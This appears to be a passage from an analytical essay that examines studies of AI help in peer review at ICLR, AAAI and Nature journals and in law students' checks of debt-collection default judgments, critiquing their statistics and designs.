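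Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the controls. The first figure excludes selected reviews that the system rated as already good, so the comparison is not fully randomized. If reviewers revised none of those, they still revised 22.4% of all selected reviews (5,031 of 22,467), so being selected raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but that average includes only reviewers who chose to revise, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so. In the randomized comparison, selected reviews grew by 21 words and controls by 7, so selection added 14 words.

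People who revise seem to add text with or without an AI. If unrevised reviews in the control group grew by zero to two words, the revised ones must have grown by roughly 55 to 75 words each to produce the group's average. The feedback apparently worked mainly by getting more people to revise. Some of them might have revised after a plain reminder to reread their review, but the trial did not test this.

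In the blind preference test, two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews that had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to all revised reviews or to all reviews that received comments. The test also included no reviews that people had revised without AI feedback. The longer version may have had an advantage regardless of its content, since Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which people judging peer reviews were strongly biased by length.

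### More informative reviews may not contain more real flaws

The system's designers told it to improve a reviewer's existing points and not to suggest new ones. In one example, a reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The AI proposed asking how the method might be adapted to object detection, and the reviewer pasted in the AI's two questions word for word. The review became longer and more useful to the paper's authors, but it still reported only that one limitation.

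A false criticism can also become more informative. If a reviewer wrongly believes that a proof has a gap, the AI may ask which step is at fault, and the reviewer may answer with a detailed paragraph that is just as wrong. The two judges in the preference test would probably prefer that paragraph to the original sentence. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, an article for medical journal reviewers and editors, distinguishes studies that rate the quality of reviews from studies that plant errors in manuscripts and check whether a model finds them. The ICLR trial is the first kind of study.

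The feedback could in principle have made reviews more accurate by removing mistaken criticisms. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the AI pointed to a table with those results. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama. But such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

In the discussion that followed the reviews, paper authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback (855 words against 807), and those reviewers also answered at slightly greater length. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not significant. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the aim was to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or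 against the paper.

Reviewers' accounts fit this. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback. Of the 19 who described their revisions, 9 had added explanations or examples and 6 had made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The sample isn't representative, since 57% of respondents had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial.

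### AI reviews next to human ones

For its 2026 conference, AAAI, another large AI conference, used a system based on GPT-5 to write a full review of each of the 22,977 papers that entered the main review process (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI review replaced none of them.

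The organizers then asked paper authors and members of the program committee (the reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them) to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors themselves (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

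The mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Paper authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 0.5, whether a human or an AI wrote it, the AI reviews would average 0.36 and the human ones 0.17, a gap of almost 0.2 with no difference in quality. Biswas and colleagues analyzed the groups separately and found that authors favored AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The mix of respondents cannot easily explain the largest differences, but it could substantially distort the smaller ones. Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, and responding was voluntary.

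Even a perfect survey of this kind could not show that AI reviews made the human reviewers better, because it only compares one review with another. Every paper received an AI review, so there were no papers on which committees worked without one. Among committee members, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Those answers don't establish a benefit, because false claims can also change people's minds, and some members might have changed theirs anyway after reading the authors' reply. To measure the benefit, the organizers would have to withhold the AI review from a random set of papers and compare how many known flaws committees identified with and without it. The planned student trial with locked first reviews includes this comparison on a much smaller scale.

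Biswas and colleagues tested the AI alone on known flaws. They had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers. The review system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The test had no human participants and did not count false criticisms.

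### Scientists rate single criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. They split the human reviews into single criticisms, and 45 scientists from the papers' fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2 and, for those scoring above 0, judged whether the evidence was sufficient. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

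| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

All three models had a higher proportion of false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant.

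The instructions explain part of this. The researchers told the AI models to give at most five criticisms, with the most significant first, while the human reviews averaged about nine, which could include pointing out typos. Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the AI. The cap limits how much a model can contribute, but it should also raise the average importance of its criticisms. The best humans' criticisms earned 544 ratings that met all three standards and GPT-5.2's earned 259, so an author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible would still have preferred the best human.

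Experts also disagreed about which criticisms were correct. Two experts rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because most criticisms are correct (kappa is only 0.28). They agreed on significance 60% of the time. The experts could also tell the AI's criticisms from the humans', which came in a different format.

A reviewer would have to read the paper closely to reject many of the false criticisms. In 37 comments, experts complained that an AI had called something missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution did not correct a known bias in climate models, but the methods section has an equation for this correction. In another 54 comments, experts complained that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics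 team should publish details that such teams keep within their collaboration.

The human reviews contained no match for 26% of the AI criticisms, and the experts judged 82% of those to be correct, so an AI could add something to a human panel. But two AI reviewers were about six times as likely as two humans to make the same criticism, so a second AI would add less than a second person. Kim and colleagues did not test people reviewing with AI help. Their results show what a human reviewer could gain from the AI's list, but not whether the reviewer would recognize the 14 to 18% of criticisms that are wrong.

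### Checking court files

A default judgment is a court ruling for the plaintiff in a case where the defendant did not respond, so court staff have to check the plaintiff's documents themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the researchers built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for debt-collection cases. The assistant uses GPT-4.1 to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove the date of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the supporting quotations and tables.

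The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. All the students had 80 minutes of training, and both groups used the same checklist and case files and had up to 10 minutes per case. Three research assistants had independently checked every case, and their majority judgment set the answer key. The paper reports that each student reviewed 12 cases, which would make about 790 reviews, but the analysis covers 204 in each group, and the paper does not explain the difference.

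Students with the assistant judged 93.6% of requirements correctly, and those without it judged 88.3% correctly. This difference of 5.3 percentage points is the 6.0% relative gain reported in the abstract. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because very few requirements were unmet. Of the 1,428 judgments in each arm, 89 concerned a real defect. A student who marked everything "satisfied" without opening a file would have been right 93.8% of the time, slightly more often than the assisted group, and would have found no defects at all. Precision and recall are more useful. The paper gives them for each requirement, and the totals can be worked out from those figures:

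| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects found (of 89) | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | 145 | 77 |
| Recall | 75% | 84% |
| Precision | 32% | 49% |

The assisted students made 76 fewer errors in total, with 68 fewer false alarms and only 8 more defects found. Six of those 8 defects involved a single requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to say much about recall.

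This is the reverse of the CriticGPT study, where AI help led people to report more false problems. The difference is probably that CriticGPT wrote claims that something was wrong, whereas this assistant mostly had to confirm that a requirement was met. A student who can't find a payment date in 55 pages may conclude that it isn't there, and with a link to the right page, they can correct the mistake in seconds.

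The assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time, so most of the students' gain could have come from following it. Assisted students beat it on six of the seven requirements, but by small margins that the study does not show to be significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but for most requirements they also followed a wrong recommendation in a few cases that unassisted students got right. The paper doesn't give the assistant's precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the students removed its false alarms or found defects it missed.

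### Better results in less time

Extra reviewing time cannot explain the assisted students' gain. Let *A(t)* be the accuracy of assisted students who spend *t* seconds on a requirement, and *U(t)* the accuracy of unassisted students. The trial found that

A(37) > U(49).

Assisted students did better in 37 seconds than unassisted students did in 49. If another 12 seconds would not have made the assisted students worse, they would also have done better in a comparison at 49 seconds, by at least as much. Extra time can do harm, as the growing confidence in wrong answers in the 20-minute research experiment suggests, but 12 more seconds with a court document seems unlikely to make anyone worse.

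The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, which is evidence that they did not simply copy its recommendations. The time savings alone do not rule out copying, because accepting every recommendation unread would also have made them much faster than the unassisted group and about 4 points more accurate.

### How far a checklist resembles open-ended review

The checklist has the same seven questions in every case, and the AI has to answer all of them, so nobody can miss a flaw because they didn't think to look for it. When the AI reviews a scientific paper or a program, by contrast, it may not mention a flaw, and a reviewer anchored on its comments may not look elsewhere. A fixed list also makes false alarms easy to count, because every question has a right answer.

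The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. It cut errors by 62% for the requirement about the debt's balance and by 47% for the one about the last payment. For the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, neither the drop in errors nor the time saved was statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints reduced the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time.

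Parts of peer review resemble the court task, such as checking whether the numbers in the abstract match those in the results. Judging whether a finding is new or important does not, and in written comments on the AAAI reviews, people complained most often that the AI did this badly. The court trial is therefore good evidence that AI helps people look things up, but much weaker evidence that it helps them notice unexpected problems.

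Worledge and colleagues point out that the checklist itself may also have helped. Court staff have no such explicit list and spend about four minutes on a case. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the trial, unassisted students, who had the checklist and more time than court staff, rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects of this kind, but they also rejected many valid cases. A court could give its staff the same checklist without using AI. A third group of students, working from the files alone, would have shown how much of the improvement the checklist provides.
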